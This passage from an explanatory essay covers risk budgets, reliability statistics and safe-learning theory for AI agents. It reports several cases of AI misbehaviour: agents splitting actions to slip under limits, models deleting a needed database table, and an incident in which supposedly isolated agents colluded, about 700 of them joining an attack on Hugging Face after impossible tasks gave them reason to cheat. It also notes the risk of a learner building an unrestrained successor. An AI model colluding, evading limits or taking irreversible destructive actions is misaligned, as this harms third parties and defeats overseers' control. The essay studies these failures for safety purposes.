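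The company sets aside $7,800 for each $15,000 order, so 32 such orders fit within the $250,000 limit and the software refuses the 33rd. The company will probably lose much less than it has set aside, because the average loss is 25 cents per dollar. This is why losses in the simulation came to 48% of the limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a *circuit breaker*, which lets agents act freely until the company's losses reach the limit and then stops them all. When the breaker received loss data instantly, losses still reached 1.03 times the limit. When the data arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the buying rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control. A 3% overrun may not matter to a company that is losing money gradually, but even an instant breaker is useless when one failure ends everything, because it stops the agents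 only after that failure has happened.

Reserving in advance also stops an agent from evading its limit by splitting a large action into small ones. In one test, attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the limit for a single action. Limits on single actions let the full amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attackers divided it.

### What the budget costs in refused work

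The shared budget allowed all ordinary orders before the rush but only 14% of those during it. Some of the refused orders would presumably have been good purchases, since the price alert gave the agents a real reason to buy. Once the agents had spent the budget, even routine orders had to wait until the next period.

A larger budget lets more orders through, but when the budget was twice the company's limit, 33% of runs exceeded that limit. A budget of half the limit still let 93% of routine orders through. The company can also let a person approve a fixed number of extra orders and record them separately. In the simulation, this restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of risk that someone had knowingly accepted.

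Giving each team its own smaller budget kept one team from using up everyone's budget. When one team misbehaved, giving it a separate budget raised the share of work an innocent team could complete from 48% to 89%.

The budget also resets each period. When the researchers spread a series of transfers over three periods, 72% got through. That may be acceptable for losses that a company can absorb each day, but a daily budget would only spread out the danger of a catastrophe. Monthly risk caps for AI companies have the same problem.

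### Two other ways to keep account

A ledger can also make things worse, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *CASEL* with a system that decides how carefully to check each action of an AI agent. The software estimates the chance that a proposed action is wrong and multiplies this by the harm it would do. It then chooses the option that minimises the combined total of harm, computing and human effort: letting the agent go ahead, checking the action, trying it in a copy of the system or asking a person to approve it.

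The researchers added a ledger that summed the estimated harm of all the actions an agent took without a check. Once the total for a task reached a limit, every further action needed a check. In a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each, the ledger raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful error from 7.0% to 11.8%.

This happened because the researchers kept total spending on computing the same. When the ledger filled up late in a task, it forced checks on nearly harmless actions, which left less computing for checking dangerous ones. The version with the ledger also asked people for approval on only 4.3% of actions, instead of 8.7%, and a version without the ledger that asked equally rarely caused about as much harm. So the result doesn't show that budgets are harmful in general. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget blocks an action when it runs out, while this one adds a check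 by taking computing away from other checks.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) treats each action like a small insurance policy. The software quotes a price, which depends on how much worse the action could turn out than a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for a person to approve. If the price fits the remaining budget, the software reserves that amount and issues a permit. Before the agent acts, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed since the quote. If the price doesn't fit, the agent must take the safe alternative or refer the matter to a person.

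Chen uses Boole's inequality to limit the chance that any price is too low. If each of 100 prices has at most a 0.05% chance of falling short of the actual loss, there is at least a 95% chance that none of them does. In that case, the money set aside covers all the losses.

In a live test, three language models had to remove a database table that looked unused but was needed. Deleting it would use about 6,400 units of a model's budget, so no model could do so with a budget of 500. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did in two of five. Allowing the deletion may suit a company that could restore the table from a backup, but no budget should be large enough to allow a catastrophe.

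Splitting a large action into small ones could also get around the limit in Chen's system. The system counted a $500 refund as 675 against a risk budget of 500, so it blocked the refund. But it counted ten $50 coupons, worth the same in total, as zero because each was small enough for automatic approval. Chen fixed this by adding up what each customer receives over a period and assessing the total, so the ten coupons also count as 675.

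### When the assigned risk is wrong

A ledger limits only the risk that people record in it, which may differ from the real risk. In tests by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, when the software counted half the proper amount against the limit for each order, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, although the accounts showed nothing wrong. When it counted four times the proper amount, the agents completed only 5% of the work by value. Overcounting prevents useful work, but people notice it and can correct it.

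In another test, attackers labelled permanent transfers as refundable, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. In a third test, the event that made the agents buy also reduced the share of each order the company could recover, from three-quarters to one-quarter, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges as soon as the event began would have helped, but with a delay of five time steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was as bad as not raising the charges at all.

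A common trigger could push the total risk over the budget even though Boole's inequality holds however the risks are related. The inequality only guarantees that the total is no more than the sum of the true individual risks. Here the trigger tripled the expected loss on every order, so the figures the software was adding up were too low.

This budget can also understate the total risk because it counts each action as the loss that the action has a 95% chance of not exceeding, and these figures don't add up the way probabilities do. For example, two independent loans that each have a 4% chance of losing $100 would both count as zero, but there is a 7.8% chance that at least one of them fails. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the measure has this kind of flaw and say their system could use a different one.

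The flaw would make the method unusable for preventing catastrophes, because an action with a 1% chance of ruin and no other possible loss would also use none of the budget. Chen's guarantee has a milder version of this flaw. It allows a small chance that the amount deducted for each action is too low, and the catastrophe could occur in those cases. A budget meant to prevent catastrophes should deduct each action's probability of causing one, the quantity summed in Boole's inequality.

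Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting each action's expected harm from the budget, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its probability. Expected harms also add up correctly whether or not the actions are independent. If no estimate is too low, the expected harm from unchecked actions can't exceed the budget. But in their simulation, the estimates were too low for 54% of unchecked actions. Even an estimate that is right on average will often be too low in a particular case. Many of the errors cancelled out, so the overrun was only 2% with the main budget and 10% with one half as large. The budget also excluded harm from actions that went wrong despite a check, which was about half of the total harm.

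To keep the guarantee, the company must therefore deliberately charge too much and accept that the agents will do less. It can find out how large the excess is by comparing its charges with its later losses on real orders, and then adjust them. It can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past losses to compare.

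## What if the risks are unknown or share a cause?

When a catastrophe has never happened, people usually have to guess p, and they may overlook a flaw that all their actions share.

Suppose the first action in a series has a 1% risk. Each action may independently carry that risk, or there may be a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes the first action fatal, with every action safe if the flaw is absent. After 100 actions, the total risk is 63% in the first case but still 1% in the second. Other cases fall in between, such as a 10% chance of a flaw that gives every action a 10% risk.

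| Source of the 1% risk on the first action | Total risk, 1 action | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gambles | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% chance of a flaw that is fatal one time in ten | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that is fatal at once | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Taking fewer actions works well when each action carries an independent risk, but it doesn't help with a flaw that would cause failure on the first action, unless one doesn't act at all. Finding the flaw beforehand does help. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, an inspection that detects nine in ten lowers the total risk to 0.1%, however many actions follow. The same inspection would not reduce independent risks, because there is no flaw to find.

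People rarely know in advance which case they are in, so it makes sense to look for flaws before acting and still limit the number of actions. In the middle row of the table, about two-thirds of the total risk comes from the first ten actions, so a search for flaws that starts after those ten is too late to prevent most of it.

### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Paté-Cornell distinguishes randomness from uncertainty about a probability. Nobody can predict how a balanced die will land, but each face has a known chance. If the die may be loaded, the chances are also unknown.

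Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, so that it averages 1%. The chance of surviving 100 actions is then the average of 100% and 0.98¹⁰⁰ (13%), which is 57%. If p were exactly 1%, the chance would be 37%.

With two actions, a little algebra shows why. If p has an average of m, the average chance of surviving both is

(1 − m)² + the variance of p

The variance measures how widely the possible values of p are spread and is never negative, so uncertainty can only raise the chance of survival. The same holds for longer series because the graph of (1 − p)^n against p bends upwards, so a value of p below the average adds more to the chance of survival than a value equally far above it takes away.

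Survival should also change one's estimate of p. In the example, 100 safe actions raise the probability that p is 0 from 50% to 88% and lower the estimated risk of the next action from 1% to 0.23%, although the actions themselves have not become safer.

This compares risks with the same average, but doubts about an estimate usually raise the average. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 10%. The average risk is then about 1 in 900, eleven times the analyst's figure, and the total risk over 100 actions is 2% instead of 1%. So Taleb and colleagues were right that distrust of a model can be a reason for more caution.

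### What a clean record shows

Suppose someone has taken n actions and none has gone wrong. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit for p by finding the value that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p, the risk of failure per action, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and so np is about 3. A hundred such actions give a bound of 3%, and it takes three million to show that p is below one in a million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation.

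Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Doctors can learn little from this record, because even if the new agent were just as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

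Bayesian statisticians start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p before any test, and update it as results come in. A *uniform* prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving n actions is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of surviving 2n is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that someone who has survived n actions will survive n more:

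(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

This is only slightly more than one half. After 100 clean actions, the chance of surviving the next one is 99%, but it falls to 50% for the next 100 and 9% for the next 1,000.

A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it implies an even chance that the first action is fatal. Winkler and colleagues suppose instead that doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure it was less than five times as risky. The same 167 patients then give an upper bound of 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. The difference comes from the doctors' prior beliefs, and 167 patients are too few to show whether those beliefs were right.

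Erring on the high side doesn't always help either, because overestimating one risk can make another look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial of screening for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the rate of false alarms. If that were the true rate, the chance that Casey was ill would be less than 2%. Winkler and colleagues' estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower, which put the chance at 5.3%.

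### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that future actions resemble past ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Even a repair can invalidate a program's record, because it may introduce a new fault that could do any amount of harm.

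Safety evidence may still be useful after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely all winter and must now drive in summer. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. Under this and their other assumptions, 1,000 clean driving situations in winter count as much as about 120 in summer. The benefit of winter evidence also levels off. If the car already has 200 clean summer situations, adding 1,000 clean winter ones raises the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to only 90%.

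A move into summer is favourable, but an assessor could hardly claim that conditions were no worse after a move from summer to winter. The paper also leaves changes to the car's software for future work.

People can also mistake luck for safety when the record contains warnings. Paté-Cornell writes that before the 2010 BP oil-well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew ignored several near misses and hoped that, since the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not fail on their watch.

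Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, because nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that this absence biases estimates based on the historical record.

A simple example supports Thomas's view. Suppose 100 planets each have a 1% chance of annihilation over some period and another 100 each have a 50% chance. About 99 of the safer planets and 50 of the more dangerous ones survive. All the surviving planets have the same clean record, but about two-thirds of them are of the safer type, so their inhabitants are right to take survival as some evidence of safety.

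However, the bias does affect an outsider who looks only at survivors. Suppose 1,000 firms each take 100 actions, each with a 1% risk of ruin. About 366 firms survive, having taken 36,600 actions between them without ruin. A researcher who pooled only the survivors' records would get an upper bound of 0.008%, less than a hundredth of the true risk. A surviving firm that looked only at its own 100 actions would get a bound of 3%, which is above the true risk.

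### Can testing establish a very low risk?

Two papers from 1993 argue that ordinary testing cannot show that complex software is as safe as aircraft and power stations need it to be. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure in testing is:

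| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the rate at which testers had found faults in six experimental programs, and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed from one of them would take about 340,000 years.

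Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer knows nothing at first about a program's reliability and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the program has an even chance, for that observer, of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more.

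A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a uniform prior for its success rate still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

These limits depend on how fast engineers can run tests. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They add that such systems are rare in their field, since a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

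Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main argument twenty years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the results could recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

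### Starting with more than ignorance

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have kept the design simple, checked it line by line or proved that parts of it are correct. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini treat such work as evidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If the chance of this is c, and a faulty program fails with probability p on each use, the chance of surviving n uses is

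c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

This never falls below c, however large n becomes. It is the same as the hidden-flaw case, and it explains how an aircraft type can fly safely tens of millions of times after only about 1,000 test flights.

Nobody knows p for a faulty program, so Rushby and colleagues use whichever value gives the worst prediction. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that there is no fault, and n tests then go well. Let x be the chance that a faulty program survives n uses. The chance of a failure in the next n uses is

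0.1x(1 − x)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

This peaks at 2.6%, when x is about one half. The engineers can therefore be at least 97% sure of surviving n more uses, compared with about 50% for someone who starts with a uniform prior.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the 90% figure. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they think would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or counting how many have failed this way. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the evidence these estimates need, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

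Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs, such as being 80% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000. They consider every prior that fits this statement and report the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting future failures. They warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another. They also cite earlier findings that small departures from independence between tests can have a significant effect.

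If tests resemble one another, a thousand passes may be little better evidence of safety than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor may eventually have to become less confident as clean tests accumulate. This is because a very long clean run may be more likely from a slightly too dangerous system whose tests tend to repeat the previous result than from an acceptable system whose tests are independent.

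Rushby and colleagues also suggest approving an aircraft in stages. Regulators might first need confidence only in six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, regulators can use the longer record to approve the next six months with more aircraft. With the 90% figure, each stage that doubles the number of flights carries a risk of at most 2.6%. By 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, which is about sixteen doublings from 1,000.

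If every stage goes ahead, however, the airlines make the same flights as under a single approval, so the total risk is the same and can approach 10%. Approving each stage on its own risk has the same weakness as any limit that resets after every success. Staging helps in aviation because regulators can ground the remaining aircraft after an early crash. When the first failure would end everything, staging reduces the total risk only if near misses or other warnings lead people to stop in time.

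### Backups and copies that fail together

A shared cause can lower the total risk when a single failure is fatal, as in the hidden-flaw case. But it raises the risk when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, as when one engine fire destroys both an aircraft's main system and its backup.

Engineers often use backups to compensate for the limits of testing. For example, they can have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report that when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs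 are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

Testing may not reveal such a link. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Someone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

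The same problem affects estimates of the danger from AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on developing it, AI systems whose goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, and human oversight that catches systems whose goals do. Humanity survives if any one layer holds. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 6% if they were independent and 50% if they always failed together. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this dependence by estimating how likely each layer is to hold if the earlier ones have failed. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers still make destruction more likely than it first appears.

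An incident in July 2026 showed that copies of an AI system can be far from independent. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, based on several models, that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 made contact anyway, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

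The 1,200 agents had a common trigger, like the purchasing agents that all reacted to one price alert. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, which gave them the same reason to look for ways to cheat. Once in contact, they also divided up work and did things that none could have done alone. A planner who ignored these links and treated each agent as a separate 1 in 1,000 risk would have expected about one attacker and put the chance of ten or more at less than one in a million.

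The 700 agents were more than half of those in contact but at most a few percent of those OpenAI launched, so the incident doesn't show that most copies will join an attack. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and their data missed a small part of the activity. Even with these limitations, it is implausible that hundreds of agents joined the same attack independently.

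The incident also affects how much developers can conclude from a clean record. If 1,000 copies run for a day without trouble, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 0.3% per copy per day. But if all the copies would react the same way to a trigger that didn't occur that day, the test is closer to a single trial than to 1,000. Testing copies one at a time could also miss dangers that appear only when they work together.

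## Can one learn to act safely without ever making the fatal mistake?

A learner can avoid fatal mistakes if someone who knows how to avoid them will answer its questions. With no help and no prior knowledge, it can only find out which actions are fatal by trying them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when a learner needs only a few questions and when it has to keep asking.

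### Why trial and error fails

A *reinforcement learner* is a program that improves by acting and observing the rewards. Most such programs try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and *regret* is the gap between the learner's results and those of a good policy. Designers often prove a guarantee about regret, typically that its average per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner can make serious mistakes early on and still meet this guarantee, because later successes will outweigh them.

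These proofs assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes several forms of the assumption. Some proofs limit the loss from any one action, some restart the learner after each attempt, and some let it reach any state from any other. A surgical robot can't undo a fatal mistake the way a program learning a video game can restart after a defeat.

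Without some such assumption, no method can guarantee success. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can only guess which is which. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a more general result that any learner guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

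Earlier researchers tried to teach learners which states were dangerous. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first appeared in 2005) defines *error states*, such as the explosion of a chemical plant. The learner uses real or simulated experience to estimate the probability that its policy will end in an error state, and seeks the highest reward while keeping this probability below a chosen threshold.

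But García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such a learner has to crash repeatedly to learn to avoid crashing. When they tried the method in a business simulator, the company went bankrupt too rarely for the program to learn the risk.

Their own learner kept a record of familiar situations and handed control to a simple, safe program whenever its current situation was too different from all of them. The learner looked for improvements by randomly varying its usual actions. In the business simulator, small and medium variations never caused a bankruptcy. Larger variations earned the highest profits, but occasionally bankrupted the company.

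### A learner that can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) turned asking for help into a mathematical problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of surviving all the rounds, as in the survival formula.

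The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was. The mentor's answers are therefore the learner's only feedback.

Regret in this problem is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole series minus the learner's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of surviving and the learner has a 95% chance, the regret is four percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, with the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help approaching zero.

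Never making a fatal mistake is a much stricter requirement than the usual guarantee about averages. Suppose a learner facing T rounds runs an extra risk of 1/√T in each. The average extra risk approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The learner also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance d, the risk is at most L × d higher than if it took the mentor's action for the present situation, where L is a fixed number.

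### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment full of small, unrelated traps.

Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The environment divides this range into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner cannot infer which is safe in one section from what it knows about the others. The risk of the dangerous action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 40,000 in the middle, the most that local generalization allows. It averages 1 in 80,000.

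A learner with a million rounds and 1,000 questions can ask about at most 5% of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Over roughly 950,000 rounds of guessing, the summed hazard is

950,000 × ½ × 1/80,000 = 5.9

so the learner has about a 0.3% chance of survival.

The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With fewer than 1,000, the learner could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even a learner who was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of survival. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the environment can always use a number of sections in between, and the regret approaches 100% as the series gets longer. A learner can avoid this only by continuing to ask in some fixed share of rounds.

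### When a learner can ask less and less

The traps work because the mentor's policy has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless.

For example, the mentor might be a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The *VC dimension* is one measure of how complicated such a class is. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For these braking rules it is 1, because no rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer. For the traps it is 20,000, and it grows with the number of rounds.

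The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random and spread out enough. It also holds when an adversary chooses every situation, provided a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite. In either case, the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question approach zero.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and works as follows:

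1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action this policy recommends.
3. It searches its record for similar situations in which the mentor took the same action. If the closest is near enough, the learner acts. If not, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

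Suppose the mentor has braked for an obstacle 10 metres away and driven on when one was 30 metres away, and the learner counts distances within 2 metres of each other as similar. If the learner meets an obstacle at 11 metres and the chosen policy recommends braking, it brakes. If the policy recommends driving on, it asks the mentor, because the closest example of driving on was at 30 metres. At 20 metres, it asks the mentor regardless of what the policy recommends.

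The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits the risk added by each departure. If the learner departs from the mentor in 1,000 rounds and adds a risk of at most one in a million each time, the total added risk is at most 0.1%. For a longer series of rounds, the learner requires a closer match before it acts, so the risk from each departure falls faster than the number of departures grows. The stricter check makes the learner ask more questions, but Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

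### When actions change the world for good

A learner usually has to do more than survive, since a robot that never moves is safe but gets nothing done. In the 2025 follow-up, the learner also has to collect rewards in a world where an action can make some states permanently unreachable and nobody resets the learner.

The follow-up also measures regret differently. Some earlier researchers compared a learner with a good policy placed in whatever situations the learner reached. By that standard, a learner in Hell does perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the learner, so the learner's regret includes the loss from entering Hell.

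They prove that an algorithm which reliably avoids catastrophe in the original problem also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Whenever the learner departs from the mentor's policy, it slightly changes the probabilities of the states it will reach later. These changes add up to no more than R, the limit on the extra risk the learner takes over the whole series. In the worst case they cost the learner that share of the reward in every later round. If the most it can earn in a round is 1, its total loss over T rounds is at most

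(T + 1) × R

This is why the total extra risk has to shrink to zero and not merely grow slowly. An early catastrophe takes away all later rewards, so a fixed chance of one means a larger expected loss the longer the series is. If R stayed at 1%, the limit on the loss would stay at about 1% of the total reward, which is 100 rounds' worth in a series of 10,000 and 10,000 rounds' worth in a series of a million.

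The total extra risk is smaller for series planned to be longer, but it can't shrink during a series, because later care doesn't undo earlier risks. A learner that expects a billion rounds therefore has to be stricter from the first round than one that expects a thousand.

Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick removes the need to know the length of the series in advance. The learner plans for a short series and, each time it reaches the end, starts again with a plan twice as long. That works for ordinary regret, but here the risks taken under the early, looser plans would remain in the total. The learner could keep the total risk small by starting with a long plan, but it couldn't make it approach zero.

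### What the guarantee depends on

The learner can be only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per round, a learner that copies every action perfectly has no regret but still has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

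Judging which situations are similar can also be hard. The follow-up gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a learner that compared only the sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The learner doesn't need a full theory of what makes situations similar, but it must detect unfamiliar ones without error, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

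The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features that describe a situation. With n features, the follow-up's limits on the share of rounds with questions and on the average loss of reward both shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, this gives:

| Features (n) | Limit after a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1% |
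|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and a learner may do much better in practice. But a driverless car needs far more than ten features to describe a street, so the theorem guarantees little for any realistic number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner a set of existing examples, so that it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

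Current AI agents often fail to notice when they should ask. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 attempts by AI agents at long tasks, such as writing software and operating a computer. The agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and 75% of these actions were irreversible. In software tasks, agents recovered from 76% of their first mistakes whether or not they had noticed them.

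*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents became considerably safer, and only slightly less helpful, when their instructions explicitly allowed them to quit a risky or ambiguous task. The researchers tested this on only one benchmark, ToolEmu, which simulates the tools that agents use.

### When there is no time to ask

These theorems assume that the situation doesn't change while the mentor answers. A car about to hit something can't wait for an answer, and Liaw and Plaut add that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. They therefore study a learner that has no mentor but can always do nothing, or *abstain*. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner's only initial information is that its existing policy works in one familiar kind of situation and that the policy's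 results change gradually as situations become less familiar.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. The learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial, so the best it can do is abstain every time.

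In between, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once acting there has proved harmful. The learner still learns from mistakes, but only from tolerable ones. Liaw and Plaut note that, in their model, a long enough series can make up for any single loss, so no mistake is strictly irreparable.

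The method also needs a safe way to do nothing. A program that recommends medical treatments can leave a case to a doctor, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop acting, and shutting down a reactor isn't enough to make it safe.

### Making a learner wary of anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen keep the mentor but do not use a measure of distance. Their learner is Bayesian and considers every environment that a computer program could describe. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers make the learner allow for rewards as low as −L. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore treats anything new as offering a small possible gain and a large possible loss.

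The learner hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. If it assigns a probability q to getting −L forever, that value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L

This reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). With L set to 999, the learner hands over control by the time its estimated chance of permanent disaster reaches 0.2%. It also lets a mentor take over at random times so it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance that one of these random takeovers begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

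Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. They also prove that it will never be the first to cause any event that a short enough program can recognise, so it will never cause such a catastrophe if its mentors never do. However, L has to double for every extra bit in the program, so a program 30 bits longer requires an L about a billion times larger. A larger L makes the learner more cautious about everything new.

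No computer can run this learner exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work. They also warn that the learner might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

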